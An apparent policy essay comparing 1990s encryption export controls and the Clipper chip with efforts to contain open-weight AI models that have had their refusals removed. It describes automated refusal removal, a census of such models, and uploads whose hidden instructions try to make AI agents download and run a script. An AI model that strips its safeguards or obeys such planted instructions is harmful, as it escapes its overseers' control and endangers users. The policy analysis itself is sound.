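The Clinton administration did move to 56 bits that year, but with conditions. On 30 December 1996 it transferred control of all encryption exports except military products to the Commerce Department. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), most encryption still needed a licence for every country except Canada, and officials decided case by case. Mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could go through a seven-day review. A company could export 56-bit products until the end of 1998 if it promised to build or sell products with key recovery, a later name for arrangements much like key escrow. It had to submit a business plan with milestones and show progress every six months to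 keep the permission.

The transfer helped exporters less than it appeared to. The Commerce list favored them by requiring officials to consider foreign availability, but President Clinton's order removed that duty for encryption. He declared that exports could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad, and that nobody could debate the question in public or in court without exposing classified information. The rule kept the exception for books, but the government reserved the right to control printed code that a scanner could read.

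The 56-bit limit soon looked as weak as the 40-bit one had. In June 1997, thousands of volunteers pooling their computers' spare time found a 56-bit DES key after about three months. Another group needed less than six weeks in early 1998. That June, Robert Litt, a senior Justice Department official, denied that the FBI could crack DES. A month later, a machine owned by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a small charity, did it in 56 hours. Two months later, in September 1998, the government announced that companies could export 56-bit products without promising key recovery. In January 1999, the same machine and about 100,000 volunteers' computers found a key in just over 22 hours.

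### What the 1999 survey counted

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) identified 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. The researchers, most of them at George Washington University, judged the foreign products to be comparable in quality to American ones on average.

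Opponents of the controls quoted the total of 805, but only 167 of those products, about a fifth, used ciphers that the researchers counted as strong. Many of the rest offered DES. The researchers collected their data mainly from mailing lists, trade guides and companies' websites, which show that a product is for sale but not how many people use it. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, helped fund the research. Hoffman and colleagues also quote a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, according to which some foreign products were less secure than their makers claimed.

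Even so, 167 strong products were enough to show that a determined foreign buyer could get strong encryption elsewhere. The survey also gives an example of how the controls hurt American companies. Brokat, a German firm, got into internet banking because it could offer stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. In about four years it had grown to 250 employees and half the European market. By then encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so the controls had given a foreign competitor its start in a much larger business than encryption.

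Congress was moving in the same direction. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that House and Senate committees advanced encryption bills in 1999, although neither chamber passed one. A federal appeals court had also ruled against the controls in a case about source code. The administration therefore had several reasons to give way, so it's difficult to say how much the survey mattered.

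### The January 2000 relaxation

The White House announced the change in September 1999 and put it into force on 14 January 2000. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could sell encryption with keys of any length to individuals, businesses and other private customers abroad. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments. A company with an approved short-key product could lengthen the keys by sending a letter certifying that it had changed nothing else.

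The government could still see what companies were selling. Companies still had to submit most new products for a technical review, though they could usually ship after 30 days unless told otherwise. They needed a licence to sell anything other than retail products to a foreign government, and they had to report some sales afterwards. Exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained banned. So the relaxed controls still served, in a milder form, the second of the two purposes that the National Research Council had described.

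The new rule required almost nothing of people who published source code without charging for its use. They had to send the Bureau the web address or a copy of the code by the time they posted it. An email was enough, so Zimmermann could have complied in a minute. They didn't have to check who downloaded the code, and posting it where anyone could get it did not count as knowingly supplying an embargoed country. A similar rule for open-weight models would let a government know what developers had released, without restricting the releases.

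Later changes loosened the rules further. A second rule that year, also titled *Revisions to Encryption Items* and issued by the Bureau of Export Administration, ended the 30-day wait for the European Union and eight other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) extended the lighter treatment of mass-market products. Most people who published standard encryption code still had to send the email until 2021.

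### Whether the controls failed

There is a respectable case that the controls delayed the spread of strong encryption. Web browsers brought encryption to the general public, and outside North America the standard versions of the leading browsers used 40-bit keys from the mid-1990s until about 2000. For around five years, anyone who shopped or banked online with one of these versions had encryption that a well-funded agency could break almost instantly. The 1996 Commerce and NSA study found that American software still dominated world markets, and that the controls may have discouraged American producers from improving the security of general-purpose software for foreign customers. Both findings are consistent with delay. So is Brokat's success, since it filled a gap that would not have existed if the browsers had offered strong encryption.

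The case against the export controls is that anyone who knew enough to look for strong encryption could get it for free. That surely included many of the spies and criminals whose messages the government most wanted to read. Eric Young, a programmer in Australia, wrote a free library of strong encryption code for the web, and programmers around the world built on it. Another Australian, Farrell McKay, released a small program called Fortify that altered the weaker export version of Netscape's browser to use 128-bit keys. Fortify removed a deliberate limit from an American product, much as people now remove a model's refusals.

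These two accounts are consistent. The controls delayed strong encryption for people who used whatever came with their software, but did little to stop people who went looking for it. How much this helped the government depends on how many of its targets were careless, as people with something to hide often are. The intelligence agencies haven't published what they read in those years.

The delay is also easy to overstate. Most web traffic was unencrypted in the 1990s and stayed that way long after the rules changed. Mozilla's figures for Firefox show that encrypted pages reached half of all page loads only in early 2017. Website owners had other reasons to leave encryption off, such as the price of certificates and the extra work for their servers. The controls explain why encrypted connections abroad were weak, but they explain little of why a far larger number of connections had no encryption.

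Commerce did more than any single program to defeat the policy. PGP had been in circulation since 1991, and the government kept the controls for more than eight years afterwards. It relented once ordinary businesses needed strong encryption for online shopping and banking, and companies like Brokat were ready to sell it to them. No market of that size exists for models with their safeguards removed, although one does for the open-weight models they are made from.

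The evidence that export controls delayed the spread of strong encryption doesn't transfer easily to open-weight models with their safeguards removed. Where the controls worked, they changed what large companies shipped to customers who never thought about encryption. People who want a model without refusals go looking for one, as the users of PGP and Fortify went looking for strong encryption.

### Export-grade keys in 2015

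Fifteen years after the controls were relaxed, researchers found that the weak keys were still a security risk. When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s, American websites had to support the weak export methods so that foreign customers could connect. After 2000 nobody needed these methods, but many operators never switched them off.

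In March 2015 a team from the French institute INRIA, Microsoft and other institutions disclosed the flaw known as FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could alter the browser's opening message to request an export-grade key. Because of a programming mistake, several major browsers accepted the weak key the server returned, although they hadn't asked for it. The key had 512 bits, the limit set in the 1992 conditions. By 2015 anyone could rent enough computing power to break one in under eight hours for about $100. Many servers used the same key for days or weeks, so breaking one could expose many visitors. The NSA's public website was among the affected sites, and a University of Michigan scan found that 36.7 per cent of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted were vulnerable.

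Two months later an overlapping group disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, another method of exchanging keys. This time the fault was in the design of the protocol, so even browsers without programming mistakes were vulnerable. Logjam affected 8.4 per cent of the million most popular websites. About nine in ten of the vulnerable sites used one of two 512-bit prime numbers. After a week of calculations for one of these primes, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

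Both attacks required the attacker to be on the network between the user and the website, and there is no public evidence that criminals used either on a large scale. The programmers and operators who left obsolete options in place for so long also deserve some of the blame. But those options existed only because of the export rules, and the people at risk in 2015 included Americans with full-strength browsers, whose encryption the rules were never meant to weaken.

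This is the best-documented harm of the policy, and it came from requiring a deliberately weaker version of a protective product. Trained refusals don't expose the user to that risk. A closer parallel would be a rule requiring American companies to make the models they sell to foreigners worse at finding software flaws. Customers everywhere would probably then rely on code that the weaker models had checked.

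### Control over research, around 1980 and in 2026

The government worried about academic papers on encryption before it worried about encryption products. In the mid-1970s university researchers began to publish work on cryptography, a field the NSA had been used to having to itself. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned IEEE, the engineers' professional society, that authors who presented such work at an international conference might be breaking the export rules. He wrote in a private capacity, but his letter caused alarm. At a conference that October the Stanford professor Martin Hellman presented two papers on behalf of his students, because the university's lawyers thought he could better withstand a prosecution. The next year the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, ordered George Davida of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee to keep his encryption device secret, but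 it withdrew the order after protests.

The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981, a study group of academics, with the NSA taking part, recommended that researchers send their papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could publish without making them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even a voluntary system would restrain research. Some researchers sent in their papers and others ignored the scheme. Open research on cryptography still grew quickly and produced many of the methods that now protect the internet.

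A similar dispute arose in December 2026 over AI models that find weaknesses in encryption. On 2 December the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that several AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat," but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer methods. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected methods and are keeping their own techniques secret.

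Reuters then reported on 6 December that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on this kind of research. The report, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two anonymous sources. They said that people in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and that the NSA wanted to see significant findings first. The agency was also considering steps to stop customers from using commercial models to find weaknesses in ciphers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused their research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November.

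Reuters could not determine whether the NSA intends the proposals as formal requirements, who would enforce them, or how widely they would apply. The NSA, Google and Anthropic didn't respond to its questions. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that the agency has already "shut down" the research. That goes further than the sources, who describe companies that stopped when asked. But a request may not differ much from an order for a company that depends on the government's goodwill.

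Compulsory clearances would go well beyond the 1981 arrangement, which let authors decide for themselves whether to publish. Reuters calls the idea potentially the most stringent American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s. One of its sources said that some cryptographers who aren't American could lose access to their own work. Something similar happened in 1987, when the Patent Office ordered three Israeli researchers to keep secret a method they had already presented in public. The office soon had to back down.

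Restrictions might also be easier to impose now than they were on university mathematicians, because the recent discoveries came from unreleased models at a few American companies, and three companies stopped work when asked. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, thinks the government is right to decide how such research is done and who sees the results. His argument is reasonable, since a working attack on widely used encryption could do great harm if it got out before people replaced the encryption.

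Christopher Soghoian, a security researcher and critic of the NSA, expects the effort to fail because foreign AI companies will do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A two-month pause in one area of research doesn't shorten a general lead by two months, but these estimates suggest that any head start would be much shorter than the delay that export controls achieved in the 1990s.

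A long pause would also weaken defenses. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that people come to trust encryption after it survives repeated attempts to break it, and the history of the export controls supports them. Outsiders broke the 40-bit and 56-bit keys while officials were still defending those limits. The people who found FREAK and Logjam worked openly at universities and companies without needing a clearance, and several of them weren't American.

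The NSA's proposed limits on commercial models would also do little once an open-weight model had the same ability, because people could run that model with its refusals removed.

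## Whether published model weights can be contained

Anyone trying to take safety-removed models out of circulation would first need to know how many there are and who posts them. The fullest count is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a census by the AI security company 10a Labs. It covers models published on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, and applications built on such models and shared on GitHub, the main website for program code.

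### What the census counted

The researchers searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and checked everything 15 prolific accounts had published, which produced 17,727 candidates. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the candidates and filter out about three in ten as irrelevant, leaving 12,360. Of these, 3,471 were original safety-removed models and 8,164 were repackaged copies. Most of the rest were blends of several models.

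Repackaging usually means compression. Someone stores each of the model's numbers less precisely so that the file is small enough for an ordinary computer, then posts the result under their own account. Most people who alter models leave this to others. Garcia and colleagues identified at least 1,055 accounts that had posted altered models of their own. Of these accounts, 61 per cent had posted only one such model, and 24 per cent had also posted repackaged copies. Repackaging is far more concentrated, with three accounts posting 52 per cent of the copies. The largest describes itself as a team and takes requests from the public.

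Until November 2025 people posted about 89 originals a month. Then a free program automated the removal of refusals, which had previously taken some knowledge of how models work internally, and over the next four and a half months people posted about 338 a month. The program probably doesn't explain the whole rise. It accounted for 54 per cent of the originals in early 2026, so people apparently made about 155 a month in other ways, which is still more than the earlier 89. Some of those people may have used the program without mentioning it, since a fifth of all originals carried no sign of the method. The early rate may also be too low, because the census would have missed any model deleted before the search, and older models had more time to be deleted.

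Chinese models were the starting point for 1 per cent of new entries in early 2024 and 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since stayed between 43 and 51 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for four-fifths of the entries based on Chinese models, and Meta's Llama is the most common Western starting point. Garcia and colleagues think that people alter whatever is widely available rather than preferring Chinese models. Of three of the most prolific accounts, one mostly altered Chinese models and two mostly altered Western ones. A rule that bound only Western developers would have missed about half of the recent supply.

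These totals are approximate. They count repositories, the folders in which people upload files, so someone who posts one altered model in four formats may appear four times. GPT-5 sorted the candidates only once and nobody checked its decisions by hand, so its error rate is unknown. A keyword search also mainly finds models whose owners advertise the alterations. The census leaves out ModelScope, a Chinese equivalent of Hugging Face, and models shared privately. Like the 1999 survey of foreign encryption products, it measures availability rather than use. But Garcia and colleagues cite two earlier surveys that found 8,608 and about 11,000 uncensored models, so the order of magnitude is probably right.

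### What takedowns remove

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, break into them or write malicious code. It is unclear how the policy applies to a model that has only had its refusals removed, since its maker may not have intended it for any of these uses.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The person who posted it had openly advertised it for offensive hacking. About a month later, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the same person was still offering another altered GLM-5.3 on the site, as well as an altered Kimi K3.1. Other people were still advertising models there for cyberattacks. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

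The obvious difference is the removed model's name, which described it as a tool for attacks. If Hugging Face removed it for that reason, an uploader can avoid removal by describing the same file more carefully. Hugging Face could instead ban every model without refusals, but that would also remove models that security researchers use legitimately. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face gives this choice to a company that campaigns for open weights.

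In a larger removal after the census, the second-biggest repackaging account disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 copies it had posted. Garcia and colleagues write that these models persist as copies elsewhere, but they don't say how many of the 936 they found again. That count would have directly tested their main claim that models survive the removal of any one account.

In November 2026 security researchers found five harmful uploads on Hugging Face, most labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated". Two contained a Windows Trojan, a malicious program hidden in the file. The other three carried hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) found one of the files still available from Ollama, a program with its own online library of models,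 where its page showed 173 downloads. The two copies had identical digital fingerprints. Removing the file from Hugging Face had left the copy on Ollama in place, even though nobody argues that people should be free to distribute malicious models.

Fingerprint matching finds only identical files. Compressing a model changes the file, so each repackaged version has a different fingerprint, and a host that wants to find every version has to search by name and description.

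A few accounts do most of the repackaging. If Hugging Face closed the three largest, it would remove about half the copies in the census, whereas closing three typical producers' accounts would remove three or four models. But repackaging also makes each model harder to eliminate. Suppose a host finds and removes nine uploads in ten, and misses the rest at random. A model with a single upload has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. With an original and three copies, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34 per cent, and with ten uploads it is 65 per cent. Ten is realistic for popular models, since other people made about 1,800 copies of the 192 originals from one prolific producer.

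Closing the three accounts would also reduce access to ordinary models. One account has repackaged more than 26,000 models, most with their refusals intact. The effect on models without safeguards might not last, because others could still compress the originals, although a newcomer would need time to build the semi-automated systems that let the largest accounts work at such a scale.

Garcia and colleagues conclude that removing models at the producer's end does little to reduce their availability. This is convincing for removals one account at a time, but less so for a host that acts against the whole category, because every upload they counted was on Hugging Face and they found them mostly by searching for keywords, which the company could do itself. After such a removal, copies would remain on Ollama, on Chinese sites and on people's own disks, but the models would be harder to find.

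The census suggests that this would matter to many users. Of the 1,643 applications it found on GitHub that use or recommend a safety-removed model, 43 per cent mention Ollama in their instructions and 14 per cent mention a direct download from Hugging Face. Thirty per cent of the applications use or recommend a single family of altered models, which Ollama offers by default. New applications began to appear faster in mid-2025, as Ollama matured and several months before the automated program multiplied the supply of models. This timing fits what happened with web browsers in the 1990s, when most people used whatever encryption came with the product, though it can't prove on its own that convenience caused the growth.

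Alan Woodward, a security specialist at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that making such models available to everyone through Hugging Face is not helpful. Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but mass distribution lets everyone else use the models without doing that work. Takedowns can therefore reduce casual use, even though they can't stop a determined person from getting a model.

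### A file too large to print

PGP's supporters got round the export rules by printing its source code. Nobody could do this with model weights.

If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up four bits, or half a byte, the weights come to 1.4 terabytes. (The real file may be larger, because developers often store some parameters more precisely.) A connection that carries one gigabit, or a billion bits, per second would need 11,200 seconds to transfer it:

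1.4 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 11,200 seconds, or about 3 hours and 7 minutes.

Printing the file would take two characters for each byte, or 700 million pages at 4,000 characters a page. At the pace of the volunteers who scanned PGP, turning those pages back into a file would take well over 100 million hours.

| | Approximate size | Transfer at one gigabit a second | Printed pages |
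|---|---|---|---|
| PGP source code, 1997 | 24 megabytes at most | 0.2 seconds | Just over 6,000 |
| Model with 3 billion parameters | 1.5 gigabytes | 12 seconds | 750,000 |
| Model with 8 billion parameters | 4 gigabytes | 32 seconds | 2 million |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 1.4 terabytes | 3 hours 7 minutes | 700 million |

Model weights are so large that an exception for books would be useless to someone trying to export them, but their size gives little protection against ordinary copying. A three-hour wait is inconvenient but doesn't prevent copying, and all of Kimi K3 fits on a pocket-sized disk.

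Size matters much more for running a model, because the weights have to fit in the machine's memory. Kimi K3 would fill 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each, and 32 gigabytes is a lot for a home computer. A model with 8 billion parameters fits on a laptop. People who alter models seem to have machines like laptops in mind, since 41 per cent of the entries in the census have between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

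The models that spread most easily are therefore the least capable. This is reassuring for now, because removing refusals can expose only abilities that a model already has. It would be less reassuring if developers learned to make small models as capable as today's largest.

### Making, copying and running

A ban on encryption software was unlikely to reach every source, because people in at least 35 countries outside the United States were producing it by 1999. Even if the US government had persuaded a dozen foreign governments to join its controls, buyers could still have gotten the software from the remaining countries.

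Very few organisations can train a leading AI model. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), gives a timeline of the most important open-weight releases. Of the ten it lists from January 2025 to August 2026, nine came from five Chinese companies and one from OpenAI. Other countries also publish models, including one that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers (Mozilla, *The State of Open Source AI*, 2026), but none of these is among the ten. If the US and Chinese governments agreed to stop such releases, they could cut off most of the supply of new leading open-weight models, which no two governments could have done with encryption.

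This advantage disappears once a company publishes a model, because removing the refusals takes far fewer resources than training. The census found more than a thousand accounts that had posted altered models, and even the largest models can be altered quickly. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and Stokel-Walker reported that by 11 November someone was advertising an unrestricted version on Hugging Face. Others may therefore offer a new release without its refusals within days.

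Encryption software and model weights both cost almost nothing to copy, but the largest models are harder to run because they need machines that few people own. People without such a machine can still use a model if somebody sells them access. Venice.ai, a commercial service, commissioned a safety-removed model with 24 billion parameters and sells access to models without refusals, one of them for 20 cents per million tokens of input (a token is a piece of text about the length of a short word). Other people then made 73 repackaged copies of the model Venice.ai had commissioned.

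Before publication, a government would find AI models easier to stop than encryption. Once people were copying them, models would be about as hard to stop. It would be easier to stop people from running the largest models than from using encryption, but this isn't true of small models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Even without controls, publicly available open-weight models lag behind the best hosted models. This delay gives defenders some time with a new capability while its developer can still monitor who uses it.

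In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this delay with an index that combines models' scores on several tests. For each open-weight model, he found the first day that a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. The delay at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026. These figures show no clear trend.

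Other measures give longer gaps. Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI and finds that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matches the closed models of six to seven months earlier. That figure counts back from October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 had been available for about two months by then, so the delay at its release was probably closer to four or five months.

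All these numbers depend on the choice of tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) warns against measuring every generation of models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A company that uses such a model to find and fix security flaws before selling access to it gains more time than the public figures show.

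Raschka's numbers also give a rough idea of what a national ban would achieve. On 3 December 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If the United States had forbidden its companies to publish weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been available, so the ban would have added no delay. If only China had forbidden publication, Ergo would have been the best open-weight model and the gap would have been 84 days longer. Only a ban by both countries could have widened the gap much further.

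This comparison assumes that each country's developers would have done the same work without the other's models to learn from, which may be wrong. It also describes a single day, and Amazon had published Ergo only two days earlier, so a Chinese ban in November would have left a bigger gap. Still, the comparison shows how little the United States can achieve alone as long as Chinese companies publish stronger models than American companies do.

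### Beijing's own controls

In the 1990s, foreign suppliers of encryption had no reason to help the US government restrict it, and many profited from the US restrictions. Chinese companies also profit from open weights, but the Chinese government has doubts about them.

In July 2026 Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). Later that month President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, which some observers took as a decision in favour of open weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi turned next to the need for security and control, and argues that the government hadn't yet decided how to balance the two.

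On 16 October the Chinese government published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that the restrictions could apply to models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading abilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size. The draft would also ban exporting core technology from models trained on sensitive national data. The commerce ministry said the measures were meant to protect security, prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

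The Chinese draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempts internet access to models that stay on the company's servers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore keep selling foreigners access to their models while keeping the weights in China. The American order of June 2026 instead cut foreigners off from two hosted models. If the aim is to keep safeguards in place, the Chinese approach makes more sense, because a hosted model's provider can still enforce them.

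Whether the Chinese rule covers published weights depends on whether publishing a file on a website counts as exporting it, a question that Phil Zimmermann's case left open in the United States. Even if the rule does cover publication, its threshold of 2 trillion parameters will exclude most of the models people alter. A model with 8 billion parameters is 250 times too small. A company could also release a model just under the threshold, much as American software companies shipped 40-bit keys to stay within the export limit. The clause about world-leading abilities might prevent this, but officials would have to decide case by case what it means.

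The draft hasn't stopped new releases so far. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft appeared. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can close off the supply, though it is not doing so now. That would be enough to worry companies abroad that rely on Chinese models. Sharma observes that these companies can keep the weights they have forever but still depend on the developer for the next version.

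The same is true of people who use altered models. They would keep every model already in circulation, but if Chinese companies stopped publishing, the best model with its safeguards removed would fall further behind the best hosted models each month until someone else published a better one. Foreign availability is therefore a weaker objection to controls on future models than it was to controls on encryption. However, it makes the success of those controls depend on what the Chinese government decides for its own reasons.

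### What a few months are worth

Every month the encryption controls lasted benefited the government, because its agencies could read that month's weakly encrypted messages. Delaying the spread of a capable model, by contrast, helps only if people use the time to prepare. Preparing for hacking means finding and fixing software flaws and getting users to install the fixes before attackers have an equally good model.

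The months between Claude Mythos and GLM-5.3 are the best test so far. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and warned that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread to people who would not use them safely. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, and Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, considers it the first open-weight model to reach Mythos's level. In early October he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos's weights had leaked in April, since GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month and little seemed to have changed.

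Then companies and programmers disclosed a run of critical security flaws, including some in the programming language PHP and the software platform GitLab. People began to call the run "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He now expected an expensive change in how the industry maintains software, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it.

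Lambert's earlier argument was weak because a month is a short time to look for damage, and attackers don't announce what they have found. It also left out what defenders had done since April. GLM-5.3 could not help attackers exploit flaws on updated machines if defenders had fixed those flaws before August. If the weights of Mythos had leaked in April, attackers and defenders would have started at the same time. GLM-5.3 may therefore have caused little visible harm in its first weeks because the delay worked, not because the delay was unnecessary.

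The delay was also too short for defenders to finish. In October, six months after Mythos was announced, they were still finding critical flaws in widely used software, and Lambert cites a report that the people who respond to attacks were overstretched. Many organisations are also slow to install available fixes. Stokel-Walker notes that when Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on known browser flaws, the model wrote working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts. Those attacks threaten people who haven't updated their browsers, and a longer delay helps them only if they eventually update.

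By Raschka's measure, a Chinese ban would have given defenders an extra 84 days. That would help with software, where programmers can fix a serious flaw within days of learning about it. It would help much less in biology, where Amodei expects defences to take years even in the best case.

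## Key escrow and what happened when access was built in

A government that can't restrict where a product goes can still try to have a control built into every copy, as AI developers do when they train models to refuse some requests. The US government tried this in the 1990s with the Clipper chip, which strongly encrypted telephone calls but gave officials a way to decrypt them.

The chip was a response to the TSD-3600, a device AT&T announced in 1992 that sat between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Blaze (2011), who was a new researcher at AT&T at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA hurriedly designed a system with built-in access. The government persuaded AT&T to use it, and the company recalled the DES version. In return, the government agreed to buy a significant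 quantity of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each.

### How officials could decrypt a call

Clipper used Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with 80-bit keys. Skipjack had 2^24 (about 17 million) times as many possible keys as DES, so officials couldn't expect to find a key by searching and needed a copy of it.

Every chip had a 32-bit serial number and a permanent key, called the unit key. NIST, the government's standards institute, and an office of the Treasury each held a number, and recovering the unit key required both. The key had a 1 wherever the bits of the two numbers differed and a 0 wherever they matched, so 0110 and 1101 would give 1011. Neither agency could learn anything about the key from its own number, because any key was possible depending on the other number.

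A call, and a wiretap on it, would go like this:

1. The two devices agreed on a new 80-bit session key for that call only.
2. The caller's chip encrypted the session key with its unit key. It added its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from other data so that the recipient can detect errors. Together these came to 80 + 32 + 16 = 128 bits.
3. The chip encrypted all 128 bits with a "family key" that every Clipper chip shared, and sent the result ahead of the conversation. This was the Law Enforcement Access Field.
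4. The receiving chip checked the field, and would not decrypt the call if the check failed.
5. Police who had recorded the call opened the field with the family key and read the serial number. They took the number and their legal authority to both agencies, rebuilt the unit key, and used it to decrypt the session key. The session key then decrypted the call.

A device's unit key never changed, so once police obtained it to decrypt one call, only rules and procedures kept them from decrypting every other call they had recorded from that device.

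### The government's case

Officials presented Clipper as a way to keep things as they were. In the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), they pointed out that encryption protects business secrets and private conversations but can also shield terrorists and drug dealers. They said Clipper would give Americans stronger encryption than many products then on sale, and nobody would have to buy it. Police would get no new powers, since they would still need legal authorisation for a wiretap, normally a court order. Storing the keys in two places would guard against abuse, and outside experts would examine the secret cipher and publish their findings.

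But a criminal who knew that the government held the keys could buy a different encryption product. The administration hoped to make Clipper common through its own purchases. The Attorney General was to buy several thousand devices and, under a companion White House directive, pay for them from a fund of forfeited assets. In February 1994 the Commerce Secretary approved the system as a voluntary federal standard, which allowed other agencies to buy the chip too, according to the White House (1994).

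This plan was more sensible than its critics admitted. Some criminals would surely have used whatever encrypted telephone the shops sold, as with the 40-bit browsers. The government had also just shown it could get an alternative withdrawn from sale.

When asked whether they might restrict stronger encryption by law if the voluntary plan failed, officials said a policy review would consider it. They added that they weren't promising every American "an unbreakable commercial encryption product" as a matter of right. These answers gave people reason to wonder whether the plan would stay voluntary.

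### A 16-bit check

Blaze asked how the chip required people to send the access field. The NSA gave him a card called Tessera, which contained a chip closely related to Clipper with the same escrow feature, and agreed to let him publish whatever he found.

He found that the receiving chip could check only the field's checksum, which depended on the session key and on a starting value that both chips had. Without the sender's unit key, the chip couldn't check whether the field contained the right session key or whether the serial number was genuine.

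The checksum was 16 bits long, so a field of 128 random bits had one chance in 65,536 (2^16) of passing. A cheating user could feed random fields to their own chip until it accepted one, which took about 65,536 tries, and then send that field to the other device. The other device would work normally, so its user wouldn't notice anything. Police who opened the field would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key. To decrypt the call, they would have had to search the 80-bit session keys, which have 2^64 times as many possible values as the checksum.

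In *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack*, a summary posted with Blaze's permission, Steven Bellovin (1994) gave a lower average of 2^15 tries, which would take 28 minutes. That wait would be tiresome before a telephone call, but not before sending an encrypted file. Running 28 cards at once could cut it to about a minute.

NIST replied that the designers had known users could defeat the feature, but only with "substantial time and trouble." The first person to defeat it does need that time and trouble. But once a programmer has automated the search, other people can use the program without understanding it, as they now do with the free program that removes refusals from AI models.

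Two people who both wanted to evade escrow could do so more easily because, as Bellovin noted, two altered devices could communicate without any valid field. Blaze's method mattered because it let one person evade escrow while using Skipjack with owners of ordinary devices, so officials couldn't rely on the need for compatible equipment to make users comply.

Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* describes a worse trick, in which a caller sends an access field from someone else's chip and police attribute the call to the wrong person. Schneier points out that the possibility would give any defendant an excuse in court, which would undermine the field as evidence. The NSA later changed the design, but the change barely slowed Blaze's attack.

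### Why hardly anyone bought it

Opposition began before anyone knew about the checksum. On the day of the announcement, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (1993) objected that the administration had settled on escrow before asking for public comment. CPSR, a professional association, made a similar complaint in *Computer Professionals Call for Public Debate on New Government Encryption Initiative* (1993). In a March 1994 poll for Time magazine and CNN, 80 per cent of Americans opposed the chip after pollsters described it to them.

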